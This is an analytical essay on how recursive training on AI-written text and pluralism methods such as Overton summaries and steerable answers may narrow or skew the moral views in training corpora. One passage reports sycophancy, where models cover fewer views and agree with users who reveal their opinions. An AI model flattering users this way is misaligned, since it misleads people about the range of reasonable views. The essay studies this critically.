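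Selection can change the mix of views even when nobody is choosing between them. In one experiment, a model generated small pictures of ten kinds of object, and software kept those that a classifier identified most confidently, whatever they showed. The proportions of the ten kinds became more and more uneven. A preference for clear, confident moral answers could have a similar effect by favouring whichever view models express most clearly.

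Human text limits this process but does not cancel it. With the same 10% advantage and a very large K, A would settle at about 62% if people wrote half of each round's text, and at about 75% if they wrote a tenth. Both are much better than the 100% A would reach without human text, but the corpus no longer returns to the human mix the way it did when chance was the only force.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the corpus stays within a fixed distance of human text if the synthetic share is below 1/K, where K is the number of outputs in each choice. The limit is therefore a half for two outputs and a quarter for four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, show that under the same condition the loop has exactly one stable end point. They allow raters to be inconsistent and to differ from one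 another, but their equations average these differences into one appeal score for each output, so the equations don't describe groups that each select text for themselves. The condition is sometimes stricter than necessary, since Zhao, Fu and Pham use another method to prove convergence for an unlimited number of outputs, where 1/K would be zero.

### Preferences that follow the model

All these calculations assume that people's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Users select outputs as before, but after each round their preferences also move a fraction β of the way towards the new model's average output. If the model produces more of A, people come to like A more and select it more often, so the next model produces still more of it.

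Without human or other reference data, repeated training can leave any view as the only one, even if people didn't like it best at first. Wei and colleagues prove that a view will take over completely if it has a large enough early lead in both the model's output and people's preferences. With enough reference data in every round, training instead reaches the same stable equilibrium from any starting point.

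They tested this on the same kind of small pictures, with preferences moving 1% of the way each round. When users initially preferred aeroplanes and the model learned only from selected pictures, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output. With 90% reference data, all ten kinds stayed close to equal shares in both cases. They also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on news articles in four subject areas.

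The proof requires a higher share of reference data than the experiments needed for stability. Its limit on synthetic data becomes stricter as users become more selective. Even for fairly weak preferences (a selectivity of 1 in the equations), the synthetic share must be below about 0.3%. At the selectivity of 5 used in the picture experiments, the permitted share is practically zero, yet the loop was stable with 10% synthetic data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the proof uses worst-case figures. It shows that a safe level exists but is little help in estimating it.

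The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues set a goal of keeping four of the ten kinds at 8% or more. When reference data with equal numbers of every kind made up half of the training set, the four fell to between 6% and 8%. Reference data designed to protect them met the goal although it made up only a third. Similarly, a developer who wanted to keep C and D in a corpus could collect extra human writing in favour of them, instead of more human writing in general. The developer would then no longer be trying to make the corpus match the population.

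It is uncertain how quickly moral preferences follow an assistant's output. The eight-week covert persuasion experiment described earlier found very little movement on economic policy, while open conversations moved opinion considerably. The equations also keep the reference data fixed while the users change. On the web, the people whose preferences shift also write the new human text, so h would shift with them. If, in every round, 1% of the people who still rejected A came to accept it and wrote accordingly, the other views' combined share of human text would halve in 69 rounds, however much new human text was added. Text from before assistants existed would be a more stable reference, but it would also hold the corpus to the moral opinions of that time.

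### The lock-in hypothesis

The study by Qiu and colleagues that looked for narrowing in chat logs also includes a mathematical model of people and an AI influencing each other. All of them try to estimate the same unknown number. Each round, every person receives a new noisy measurement and the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's reported beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, even though it already includes their own beliefs. They therefore count the same evidence twice and report greater confidence, which the AI passes on to everyone.

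Let N be the number of participants, including the AI, so that there are N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as one's own. On every trip from the people to the AI and back, recycled confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The group becomes locked in to a false estimate when:

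(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so the errors in the first few measurements outweigh everything people learn later. Below it, everyone eventually reaches the right answer. A group of 100 people would pass the threshold if both weights were slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that adding people wouldn't automatically push a group past it, because people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

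This model applies only partly to moral diversity. Everyone in it measures the same quantity, so they end up agreeing whatever happens, and the threshold determines only whether they agree on something true. People who disagree about eating meat may instead have different values, which further measurements wouldn't reconcile, and there may be no correct answer for them to find. The double counting still applies to moral views, because an assistant that reports a majority view can make its users more confident in that view without giving them any new reason to hold it.

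Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which beliefs were written as sentences. A hundred copies of the language model GPT-4.1 Nano played members of the public, with opening positions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read all their statements and issued one combined statement. The members then revised their own. The four topics included population decline and whether public debate in the United States has become stupider. On every topic, the members converged near one end of the range of opinion, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, opinions that had formed two camps and averaged about 0.5 ended up clustered around 0.9.

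Some convergence was to be expected, because the researchers told the members how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The members were also copies of one model, which probably agree more readily than people do. The extreme final positions are more surprising, because averaging opinions should produce a moderate consensus. Some members did become more hedged, though how often varied with the language model. The results might differ if the authority described the disagreement instead of issuing a single statement.

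The chat logs provide the only evidence from real users. Qiu and colleagues treat the downturns at version changes as possible signs of a loop because other influences usually change gradually, but whether they appear depends partly on the measure used. At the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, two alternative measures showed declines too small to distinguish from chance, and another suggested an increase. The researchers suggest establishing the cause with randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

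### What happens to real text

The equations represent views as items on a list, but language models learn from whole texts and can drift in ways the equations leave out. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight models from six organisations on a shared pool of text that the models had written. Over five rounds, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. This drift differed from the classic form of collapse because no model began repeating itself.

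The drift wasn't due to chance either, because two runs with different random draws drifted in almost exactly the same direction. The models seem to share a tendency that repeated training amplifies. Increasing one model's share of the pool from an eighth to nine tenths did not pull the others towards its style, but it slowed the drift by about two and a half rounds. In two other runs, human text made up a quarter or a half of the pool, which also slowed the drift but didn't change its direction. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the drift would eventually have stopped, as the loop equation suggests it should. Liu and Han measured style, so their results don't establish whether a shared moral leaning would build up the same way.

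Repeated training can change a model's social biases while a standard measure of its quality improves. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on professional biographies it had written. In one version of the experiment, a measure of how unequally the model recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. That figure overstates the improvement, because the researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own synthetic text, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42 to 32. In another version, the gender gap grew and then shrank again. A developer who monitored only perplexity would have missed the change in bias, and could miss a shift in moral views for the same reason.

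The experiment that comes closest to testing moral views is about politics. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations with models of one to two billion parameters. Each generation wrote new posts, which were added to a growing pool along with new human posts. The next model then trained on a sample from that pool. On one collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The losses were larger at an eighth and a quarter, and levelled off once half or more was synthetic.

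Results differed for other datasets. One collection of Reddit posts lost both quality and diversity, another lost little of either, and Wikipedia text deteriorated most at intermediate synthetic shares. To find out why, the researchers divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to deteriorate more, while those with higher-quality writing and a wider range of meanings tended to hold up better. This is mildly encouraging for moral debates with many distinct positions, although the researchers did not examine moral text separately.

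They then trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text together, to test whether the properties of one source affect what happens to another. Of the 21 statistically significant relationships they found, 18 were within a single source. Only 3 of the 72 possible relationships between sources were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. An advice forum and an online encyclopaedia could therefore change independently even if the same models learn from both. A figure for the whole moral corpus could stay level while C disappeared from the forum and became more common in the encyclopaedia.

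For the political experiment, Kovač and colleagues mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators in five proportions. Another language model rated the political lean of the results. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing mixes became more moderate. A moderately left-wing mix moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up on the left. A pull towards one point somewhat left of centre would produce all of these outcomes. In the loop equation, q would then move any corpus part of the way towards the model's default position.

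Tweets at both extremes became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the proportions of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same. This change matters more for diversity than the average, which doesn't show it. If moral text behaved similarly, firm statements of C and D would give way to noncommittal ones, and the average opinion might barely change.

That condition may well not hold. Senators' tweets are short and partisan, and they come from one country. The experiment also leaves out people choosing which outputs to keep and changing their minds after reading them. The models were trained only to imitate text, without the post-training that narrows most assistants' answers, so the pull towards a default could be stronger in a deployed assistant than in these models.

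## Overton pluralism: answers that list the reasonable views

An Overton assistant answers questions about eating meat with a summary of the debate rather than a verdict, and everyone who asks gets much the same summary. What later models learn from these answers depends on which views the summary includes and how it presents them.

### Building the window

Sorensen and colleagues suggest building an Overton window by asking people an open question, grouping similar replies, and then polling people on which of these views are reasonable. The assistant's answer should cover every view judged reasonable.

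The candidate views can come from surveys, online discussions or a language model. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked survey participants to write their own opinions in 75 to 300 characters. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split the comments from about 1,200 Reddit discussions into separate claims. It is cheaper for a developer to have a language model list the views and ask people to check them, but people who only check a list may not notice what is missing.

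Poole-Dayan and colleagues grouped participants by their votes on one another's statements rather than by the wording of their replies, which is unreliable because people on opposite sides of a question use many of the same words. Each participant marked "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for large online consultations, then put people with similar votes into the same cluster. The number of clusters was not fixed in advance, because the algorithm split off people whose votes fitted no cluster and merged clusters that were nearly alike. On the political questions, the number ranged from 3 for transgender rights to 19 for firing government workers. Participants agreed with 85% of the statements they saw from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters, so the clusters overlap but reflect real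 disagreements.

The next step is to decide which views are reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted every cluster, even if it contained only one person. About 60 people answered each question, and a survey that small can miss a view entirely. If 2% of people supported D, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 30% of the time.

Finally, the model has to write the answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing many replies from a model, perhaps by asking for variety, and training the model to combine them into one. This works only for views the model already produces. People can also write the set of views by hand.

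### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for judging the result. Let O_H be the set of views that people support, and O_M the set of views in the model's answer:

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Coverage is the share of people's views that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the answer's views that people actually support. If people hold four views about meat, an answer that lists three of them has a coverage of 3/4 and a validity of 1. An answer that lists all four plus six that nobody holds has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 4/10.

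Adding views to a list can raise coverage but never lower it, so a developer who measured only coverage would reward padding. Repeating a supported view can also hide the padding by inflating validity. If the ten-item answer restated C five more times, software that treated each version as a separate view would count 9 supported views out of 15, and validity would appear to rise from 40% to 60%. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing duplicates.

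Both formulas also require deciding when an answer includes a view. A bare mention is an easy standard to meet. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that models mentioned nearly all the relevant values in medical cases. Their coverage, weighted by physicians' preferences, averaged 0.85. A similar score for emphasis averaged only 0.62, because the models concentrated on some of the values they mentioned. An answer about meat could likewise mention D and still spend most of its words on A.

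### How much of the window models cover

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a stricter standard by asking whether the people who hold a view feel that the answer represents it. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 about everyday values, such as whether it is wrong to leave a dog outside all the time. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions, then rated eight models' answers to the same questions from 1 to 5 for how well each represented their own perspective. An answer counted as covering a view if the cluster of people who held that view gave it an average rating of at least 4.

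The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1, after adjusting for differences between questions. A typical answer therefore failed to represent about six in ten views, as judged by the people who held them. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, but only the lowest-scoring model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, differed from the average by more than chance could easily explain. A model that satisfied only one cluster per question would have scored 0.17. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.69.

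This score gives every view equal importance. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. In the meat example, an answer that represented only A and B would have the same unweighted score as one that represented only C and D, 0.5, but their weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. In the real answers on gun control, OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of the six views, for an unweighted score of 0.33, but about 66% of participants held one of those two. The other seven models represented none of the six.

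The weighted scores averaged 0.48. An answer that satisfied only the largest cluster on every question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored below that. Trying to include several views therefore did not make these models' answers represent more people than a good statement of the most common view would. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large clusters may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which would make a high average rating harder to reach.

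The unweighted score has the opposite weakness, because it can depend on very few people. On diversity programmes, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for representing one of four clusters. That cluster contained 1.7% of the participants, or about one person. Neither score penalises an answer for including views that nobody holds, so OvertonBench measures coverage but not validity.

Newer models don't score consistently higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated answers from three models released in 2025. Their project page lists human ratings only for the eight original models. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. The older o4-mini still led with 0.36. The predictions ranked the original models in much the same order as people had,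 but they overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10, so small differences mean little.

### Training models for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover more views. They started from a dataset of social situations. For each situation, a language model had listed relevant perspectives and people had reviewed them. They removed near-duplicate perspectives and added others until each situation had at least five. The models first learned from 16,000 example answers, each with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary.

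The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a group of answers to the same prompt, software scored each one, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. An answer could get up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct and 0.2 for correct formatting. To measure coverage, the software matched each perspective in the answer with at most one perspective in the dataset, which prevented one vague sentence from counting as several views.

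The training worked well on new situations from the same dataset. The main test estimated, from 0 to 100, how strongly an answer implied each listed perspective. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 27 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 47 without that request. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39 with the request.

After training, Qwen3-8B no longer had an advantage over GPT-5.4 on a modified version of OvertonBench, which used a different prompt and an AI judge instead of human raters. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.34 to 0.43, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. Some of what the small model learned carried over to other questions, but part of its lead on the first test probably came from learning which kinds of perspective the dataset contained. Because of the changes to the prompt and judge, these scores aren't comparable with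 the human raters' scores.

Fu and colleagues also found that when they removed the reward for distinctness, a model's answers kept growing longer after about 20 training steps, with no gain in coverage by the end. Restoring the reward stabilised their length. However, the reward doesn't guarantee that the views are valid, because it doesn't penalise an invented view that differs from the others in the answer. The target also came from a language model, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it may lean towards the values of majority groups. A high score therefore shows that one model covers the views another model listed, which may not include everything people believe.

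### How variety moves from between answers to within them

Ordinary post-training can produce answers that present several views, even though it doesn't explicitly reward covering them. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 before and after post-training. They sampled five answers from each model to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones.

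After post-training, answers to the same question were much more alike. Their average vocabulary overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the contested questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. The answers to contested questions were also about eleven times as long. Length can't fully explain the increase in overlap, although longer texts on one subject tend to share more words. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions were only a quarter as long as the post-trained Llama model's, and they overlapped even more.

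Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 classify each answer to the contested questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Before post-training, most answers took one side, and answers to the same question often differed. Afterwards, most answers consistently presented both sides. They were also longer, and a single answer contained most of the useful content that had been spread across several of the original model's answers. The content that the post-trained model left out was usually unhelpful.

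This finding is compatible with Sorensen and colleagues' result that post-training moves models away from the distribution of public opinion, since few people answer with both sides. It is also compatible with the low scores on OvertonBench. An answer that presents both sides of a political question covers two broad positions, while participants' votes on these questions formed an average of 9.6 clusters per question.

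Lake and colleagues tested only small models from several years ago, on two collections of English questions, and relied on GPT-4 for most of the judgments. Their results also don't show what happens when users reveal their own opinions. Mundada and colleagues found that models then cover fewer views. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that this tendency to agree with the user also affects later models, through the preference data developers collect from such conversations. An Overton assistant would have to keep listing the other views even when the user doesn't want to hear them.

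In another experiment, Lake and colleagues gave the original Llama model good examples and a short summary of the desired content. It could then write answers nearly as similar to the post-trained model's as the post-trained model's answers were to one another. Post-training seems mainly to select and combine what the model has already learned. This matters for repeated training because if D vanished from the initial training text, a preference for many-sided answers would be unlikely to bring it back.

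### What many-sided answers do to a corpus

None of these researchers trained a later model on Overton answers and measured its moral views, so the effect on a corpus has to be inferred, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. Suppose people write 80% of the moral corpus, with the four views in their original shares, and Overton answers make up the other 20%. Suppose also that all documents are equally long, each human document mentions only the view it argues for, and each Overton answer gives the four views equal space.

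| View | Share in human text | Documents that mention it | Share of all text about it | Documents that argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: permissible | 60% | 68% | 53% | 48% |
| B: permissible if treated well | 30% | 44% | 29% | 24% |
| C: wrong | 8% | 26.4% | 11.4% | 6.4% |
| D: all commercial use wrong | 2% | 21.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |

The number of documents that mention D rises more than tenfold, while the number that argue for it falls by a fifth. A model trained on this corpus would see many statements that "some people" believe D, but few defenses of it. The model would probably still be able to identify D as a view, but it might become worse at arguing for it. A single sentence in a summary has room for perhaps one reason. If every summary says that C's supporters object to animal suffering, the extra mentions of C will not include their arguments about killing, slaughterhouse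 workers and the environment.

Whether the corpus becomes more diverse depends on how we measure diversity. Measured by share of text, the effective number of views rises from 2.6 to 3.1, because the summaries give more space to less common views. We can also count kinds of document, with Overton answers as a fifth kind alongside the four that argue for a view. The effective number of kinds rises to 3.5 when Overton answers make up 20% of the corpus, but falls below the original 2.6 once they make up more than about two thirds. At 90% it is only 1.5, because almost every document is then an Overton answer that mentions all four views.

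Lake and colleagues measured an increase in word overlap, which supports the idea that these documents would be alike. The sameness could extend to fixed phrases, since the models that Fu and colleagues trained introduce each perspective with "In the perspective of". If answers about meat also began with A and ended with D every time, later models could learn that order as the normal way to discuss meat. The experiments on repeated training described earlier show that shared habits of style can grow from round to round, but they didn't test the order of views. A developer could reduce this risk by shuffling the order and choosing different reasons for each answer, but the answers would still be summaries and wouldn't replace the missing advocates.

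### False balance

Two of the four views in the example answer condemn eating meat, although only 10% of the human-written texts do. A reader could conclude that opinion is evenly divided, and a model trained on many such answers could learn the same. How the answer divides the views can make this worse. If it split C into an objection to suffering and an objection to killing, three of the five views would condemn eating meat, even though nobody had changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn that giving views equal weight has this effect in any system that combines perspectives.

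The problem is more serious when a question has a correct answer. One of the contested questions that Lake and colleagues used was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that presents both sides would mislead people. The definition of Overton pluralism excludes such answers, but it is harder to apply when a moral view rests on a factual mistake. An assistant can include the view and correct the mistake, but then its answer no longer treats every view alike.

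Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. The example answer could say that about 60% accept A and 2% accept D. Readers would then know that the views aren't equally common, and a later model could learn the proportions as a fact, even from a text that gives each view the same space. But the model wouldn't necessarily answer in those proportions.

The remedy works only if the figures are right. Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models struggled to express support and certainty. When Mundada and colleagues asked models to rank opinions by their popularity on Reddit, the models did poorly, and training on human preferences seemed to distort the rankings further. A developer could avoid the guesswork by having the assistant look up a survey, where one exists. The answer would also need to name the population surveyed, since American adults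 and philosophers, for example, differ widely on eating meat. It would need to give the date too, because copies of the answer could stay in training data long after the figure was out of date.

An answer that covers more views may still not seem fair to readers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results for seven models with an earlier study in which people judged the same models' political slant. Models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to test coverage and perceived neutrality separately. A vague answer can seem neutral because it leaves out every view that might annoy someone.

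### Who sets the window

Every way of building the window gives some people more influence than others. OvertonBench reflects Americans who take paid online surveys in English. Language models had some influence too. For the 45 everyday questions, the earliest participants voted on model-written statements because few other participants had written any yet. The dataset that Fu and colleagues used depends much more heavily on a model.

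Mundada and colleagues relied on Reddit, and a reviewer of their paper objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and politically atypical. They replied that they would describe their results as specific to Reddit, and that others could apply the method to better sources. The reviewer also objected that they treated rare opinions much like popular ones, although the idea of an Overton window implies some attention to how common views are. They answered that they were following the usual convention in research on Overton pluralism. The definition permits both readings, because a view can qualify with or without wide support.

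Wu and Bodhwani suggest recording who proposed each view, who judged it reasonable, and where those judges disagreed. They also propose separate windows for different groups. An assistant could then explain that one view has support across a whole society and another mainly among vegetarians. Somebody would still have to choose the groups and the cut-off, but users could see those choices and dispute them. The choices matter more for training data than for any one conversation, because if a single developer's window shaped millions of published answers, its omissions would be repeated across the corpus. Developers with different windows might fill some of one another's gaps.

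The cut-off especially affects views that few people hold. If a 5% minimum removed D from the Overton answers in the table, the share of documents that mention it would drop from 21.6% to 1.6%, which is lower than in human text alone. Later generations may accept some views that have little support today, and a fixed window would leave those views out in the meantime. Fu and colleagues define the window as changing over time, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that benchmarks must keep up with it. New polls would help, but a view could be added only after it had gained support, which may be harder if assistants never mention it.

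Admitting views on the strength of their arguments would avoid that delay. For example, philosophers could judge whether the case for D is serious enough. But this gives experts, who have their own biases, more power over which views are included. Lowering the cut-off is simpler, but it makes answers longer and lets in views that are rare because they are badly reasoned. A low cut-off would be easier to defend if the assistant said how widely each view is held, because readers could then see that a view was rare and the assistant wouldn't have to hide it.

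## Steerable pluralism: answers from a perspective the user chooses

An Overton answer with a 5% cut-off would leave out D, the view that all commercial use of animals is wrong. A steerable assistant could still write a full defence of D for anyone who asked. Whether that helps keep D in training data depends on how faithful the defence is and how many people request and publish one.

### Ways to steer a model

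The easiest way to steer a model is to write an instruction, such as "Answer as a Kantian would". A user can also put examples in the prompt, perhaps ten earlier judgments by a person or group, and let the model continue the pattern. A stored user profile, with notes on someone's background or opinions, can steer every answer without a new instruction. For a more lasting effect, developers can train separate reward models that each score answers by how well they express one value or outlook, and then train the assistant on those scores.

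Some of these methods give the model much better evidence than others. The label "American vegetarian" names a group without describing what its members think, so the model has to rely on whatever its training text associates with the label. Wu and Bodhwani consider recorded judgments stronger evidence, but these also have limits. People can choose only among the answers offered, and a user may keep engaging with an answer without agreeing with it.

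Researchers can also steer a model by changing the lists of numbers it uses to represent text internally. They add another list to these, called a steering vector, to push the output in some direction. A common way to make the vector is to record the model's numbers with and without an instruction, then take the average difference.

### Testing whether an answer is faithful

A model can respond strongly to an instruction and still misrepresent the outlook. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare both the default answers and the steered answers with those of real people in the group:

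improvement = D(default, group) − D(steered, group)

Here D is a distance between two sets of answers, and it is zero when they match. Suppose 70% of a group think eating meat is wrong, the default model answers "wrong" 5% of the time, and the steered model answers "wrong" 100% of the time. Steering reduces the distance from 65 percentage points to 30, an improvement of 35, but the steered model never gives the answer held by the 30% who disagree. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the instruction and including questions on which the group thinks like everyone else, where steering should change the answers very little.

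Checking whether an answer follows a moral theory requires judging its reasoning, because a survey can't settle what the theory implies. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) used a language model to grade answers to moral dilemmas on how far they applied Kantian ethics and, separately, utilitarianism. An answer could earn up to two points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. The total was divided by six to give a score between 0 and 1. Answers earned no points for merely naming the theory or reaching the verdict its followers would expect.

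Instructions worked well in all three small open models tested. Asking for one theory raised its score and lowered the other's, and the gap between the two changes was between 0.75 and 1. Steering vectors failed because the Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores in the same way. At the stronger setting, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word. Most of each vector was a general push to apply some ethical theory, and only 5% to 8% of its squared length was specific to one theory. A developer who used such vectors to produce "Kantian" and "utilitarian" training texts could therefore end up with the same blend of theories in both sets.

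*Where Paths Split* (2026) steers models between the same two theories, but measures success by the probability that the model opens its answer with the word "deontological" or "utilitarian". The paper's reason, that free text is hard to score even for people, is fair. But a model can choose the right label and then reason badly, and later models would learn from the reasoning rather than the label.

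A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, looked for this in 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. They used statistics to infer how much weight the court and each of ten models gave to 45 features of a case, then compared the two sets of weights on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Without guidance, the models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. A written description of the court's weights raised GPT-5.4-nano from −0.21 to about 0.70, while the models that already matched the court hardly changed. An instruction that works in one field may do little in another. The same method did much worse on a German bank's credit decisions, where no model scored above 0.21.

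### Simulated members of a group are too alike

Most tests of steering towards groups use survey simulation, in which researchers describe a respondent to the model, ask it the survey questions, and compare many simulated respondents with real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) did this for three surveys of Americans, giving each simulated respondent an age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

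The simulated people followed the party line far too closely. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it does among real people, and their opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model tested, had the worst results. On the one survey it was given, the spread of opinion within a party was only 41% of the real spread.

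Making the model's output more random, asking it for diversity, or giving each simulated person a life story weakened the excessive correlations, but mainly by making each simulated person's answers inconsistent. When one model answered the same questions twice, its consistency was only 33% to 59% of the level real people showed over ten days. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person lasting quirks, such as a low interest in politics or an unusually liberal view on one subject. The remaining errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

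Two other studies also found that simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real pairs. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 imitate 2,012 respondents in Singapore, and 19 of their questions asked whether some behaviour is morally justifiable. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the model understated how much opinions vary and distorted which opinions go together.

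When a model answers from the perspectives of different groups, it can exaggerate or understate the differences between them. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the simulated answers for each country were from the average across all countries, as a percentage of the same distance among real people. When the prompt described the respondent only as someone born and living in the country, differences between countries were 184% to 501% of their real size. When it gave a detailed invented biography, they were 14% to 59%. The biographies probably caused part of this reduction, because the method chose their details without regard to country. The detailed method usually scored best on ordinary accuracy measures, so a developer who relied on those measures would usually have picked the method that reduced national differences the most.

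Chae and colleagues used surveys with fixed options and tested only open models, none at the frontier, so their findings may not apply to essays or to frontier models. But if steered essays have the same fault, they would reduce the variety within each view. A hundred users who asked for a vegetarian's opinion might get a hundred versions of the same moral argument, even though many American vegetarians give health as their reason.

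### What users request and publish

A steerable assistant has no mix of views of its own to pass on, except in its default answers. The mix that reaches the web depends on how often users ask for each view and how often they publish the result. If uᵢ is the share of answers that express view i, and kᵢ is the fraction of those answers that users publish, the view's share of published answers is:

qᵢ = uᵢkᵢ / Σ uⱼkⱼ

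Neither factor depends directly on how many people hold the view. Someone who holds B may never need an essay about it, while a campaigner for D may need one every week. A student may ask for a defence of C for a debate without believing it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people ask about eating meat. Of these, 9,000 name no perspective and get the default answer, A. The other 1,000 ask for a particular view, and campaigners are overrepresented among them. Users publish 2% of the default answers and 10% of the requested ones, since people who request an argument often have a use for it.

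| View | People who hold it | Requests that name a view | Published answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: permissible | 60% | 30% | 75.0% |
| B: permissible if treated well | 30% | 20% | 7.1% |
| C: wrong | 8% | 35% | 12.5% |
| D: all commercial use wrong | 2% | 15% | 5.4% |

A, C and D gain, while B falls to less than a quarter of its share among people. B loses because it is neither the default nor a cause that many people campaign for. Moderate positions could often be in this situation.

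The default matters so much because most people in the example never change it. Default answers make up 180 of the 280 published answers, even though users publish requested answers five times as often as default ones. If half of all users named a perspective, with everything else unchanged, A would fall to 42% of published answers, below its share among people. The companies that run assistants could use their logs to measure what proportion of real users name a perspective.

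Someone also has to choose the default, and models differ greatly when nobody steers them. In Weller and Barkett's study, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of 600 loan applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% of the same group, half of whom the bank had rated good risks. Sorensen and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models' opinions leaned towards those of male, White, American, liberal and wealthy people. Adding steering doesn't necessarily correct such a lean, and users who never choose a perspective will still get it. With an Overton default, 64% of the published answers in the example would be summaries of the debate, and the rest would advocate particular views in the proportions users requested.

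### An argument without its instruction

The steered answer in the first section's example began with "On that view". A user who wants an opinion piece will delete those words and publish the rest without the instruction, so the text on the web will state without qualification that killing animals for food violates their rights.

For a later model, the difference is between two kinds of prediction. A chat log that includes the instruction teaches the model what to answer when someone asks for an animal-rights view. The published text teaches it what people say about eating meat. In symbols, where x is the question, y the answer and a the requested perspective, the log provides examples of P(y | x, a). The web provides examples of an average over requests that nobody can see:

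P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) P(y | x, a)

Here P(a | x) is the share of published answers for which users requested perspective a. If campaigners publish many requested defences of D, the later model becomes more likely to defend D to people who never asked for that view, because it cannot distinguish those texts from sincere ones.

Users who publish these answers under their own names are often sincere. A vegan who asks for a defence of veganism and signs it believes what it says, so the text is misleading only about who wrote it. The debate student's essay isn't evidence of what the student believes, and neither are the fifty articles a marketing firm orders for a client, though they look like the work of fifty people who care about the subject. The place of publication restores some of the lost information. A model can learn to associate defences of veganism with vegan websites rather than with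 people in general, but an answer pasted into a general advice forum lacks that context.

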